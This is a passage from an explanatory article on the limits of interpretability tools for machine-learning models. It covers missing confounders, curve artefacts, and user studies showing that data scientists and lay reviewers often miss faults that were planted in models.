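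In a second model, which predicts death within 90 days of a hip replacement, a group of facts about the patient's neighbourhood was about eight times as important as race. These included household income, education and the share of residents born abroad. Bosschieter and colleagues take this as evidence that social conditions matter more than individual inputs suggest. But neighbourhood facts are often correlated with race and may carry part of its effect, so the comparison does not show that race matters little. The estimates also rest on few deaths, since about 0.3% of the 105,336 patients died.

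Group importance is mainly useful to an editor for revealing an undesired effect that is too weak in any one term to attract attention. For example, an editor could group all the inputs that might act as proxies for race and measure their combined importance. But someone has to think of the group first, and there are as many possible groups as there are combinations discussed earlier.

### Causes that nobody recorded

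Comparing more models or grouping their inputs cannot reveal a variable that is missing from the data. Suppose two hospitals find that 20% of patients with a high level of a substance in their blood die, compared with 10% of other patients. In the first hospital, the substance damages the heart. In the second, it is harmless, but an infection that nobody tested for raises both the level of the substance and the risk of death.

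The recorded data from the two hospitals look the same, so the same program would produce the same model for both, with identical ICE curves, heat maps and interaction scores. A drug that removes the substance would save lives only in the first hospital, but no way of varying the inputs could show which hospital the model came from. The Christchurch earthquake model has this weakness because its inputs do not include soil type.

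Sometimes the effect of a missing variable is visible in a plot. Chang and colleagues plotted the risk of death in intensive care against a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. The risk dropped sharply at exactly 332, the average value. Doctors seldom order this test for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in missing results with the average. Like the zeros for blood urea nitrogen in the pneumonia model, this value reflected the doctors' unrecorded judgement of the patient.

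The trace is visible only if the model can represent it. An EBM showed the drop at 332, but a spline model was too smooth to show it. The spline's curve was distorted between about 300 and 600, and the model underestimated the risk for patients in that range. This is a reason to prefer tree-based curves when looking for such effects, even if a smooth curve looks more plausible.

Tree-based curves can also contain jumps that are not real. In the same intensive care data, an EBM showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors using these values as thresholds and treating patients just above them more aggressively. This is plausible, but at least part of the pattern may come from the algorithm. In their own simulation, which kept the patients' real blood pressures but generated new outcomes from a smooth curve, the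 tree-based models still showed an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

The better solution is to record the missing variable or run an experiment. A reviewer can at least ask, for each surprising effect, what people did between measuring the inputs and observing the outcome. The doctors in the 1990s explained the asthma effect this way without any treatment data, but the rule they were reviewing was strange. If an unrecorded cause produces a smooth curve in the expected direction, the plot gives reviewers no reason to ask about it.

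### People who do not see the fault

A plot that clearly shows a fault helps only if someone recognises the fault. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with data scientists. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems at work, then planted such problems in census data and trained models to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars. Eleven other data scientists received a tutorial, examined a model and answered questions about it. Six used an additive model from the InterpretML library, and five used plots of Shapley values for boosted trees.

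| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 of 11 |
| Some predictions were wrong, and the model needed improvement | 8 of 11 |
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns held the same information on education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

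The participants did best when the researchers asked about the problem directly. For the first row, the researchers asked whether the model would work on current data. For the third, they asked only about the relationship between age and income, and most participants missed the fault even though it made the predictions spike at age 38. Eight of the eleven participants also missed the duplicated education columns, a simple case of concurvity.

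These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from eleven people. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. Participants also tended to favour deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though this was less common among experienced people. The reviewers in Münster similarly reported trusting the algorithm more when they understood a curve less.

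Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether people can find a fault in a model without knowing what to look for. They trained image classifiers on pictures with an added signal, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of one age group. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other pictures switched more than 85% of its answers to the associated class; for a sound model, the figure was below 10%.

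In the user study, 200 people judged models that identify dog breeds. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible false signals. Some participants saw only the models' predictions. Others also saw heat maps of the pixels that influenced the prediction, scores for how much named concepts such as stripes mattered, or the training images with the most influence. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

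| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw an explanation rated the flawed model a point lower than those who saw none, but they still did not reject it. Only people who were warned and saw concept scores leaned toward rejecting it. Someone must also name a concept before it can be scored, so concept scores cannot reveal a signal that nobody has thought of.

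The heat maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For dog pictures, one simple type of map scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. A reviewer could not have used these maps to tell the two models apart.

This study covered only image models and did not include shape functions or partial dependence plots. Tabular inputs have names, so a reviewer can at least plot each one. But nobody can look at every combination of inputs, so a reviewer checking combinations is more like the participants who received no warning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to Adebayo and colleagues with a way to score any type of explanation on this task, and argues that some types may be effective even if the signal is unknown. However,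 people can still miss a fault when an explanation contains enough information to expose it.

A team could measure how much its reviewers miss by planting faults, as Kaur and colleagues did with data scientists and Liu and Yang did with a language model. If the reviewers find four of ten faults planted in a copy of the model, they have probably missed some real ones too. Questions about specific problems should also help, judging by the first row of the census results, but not with problems nobody has imagined. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* warns that a model's owner can make plots look harmless, so reviewers also have to consider who supplied them.
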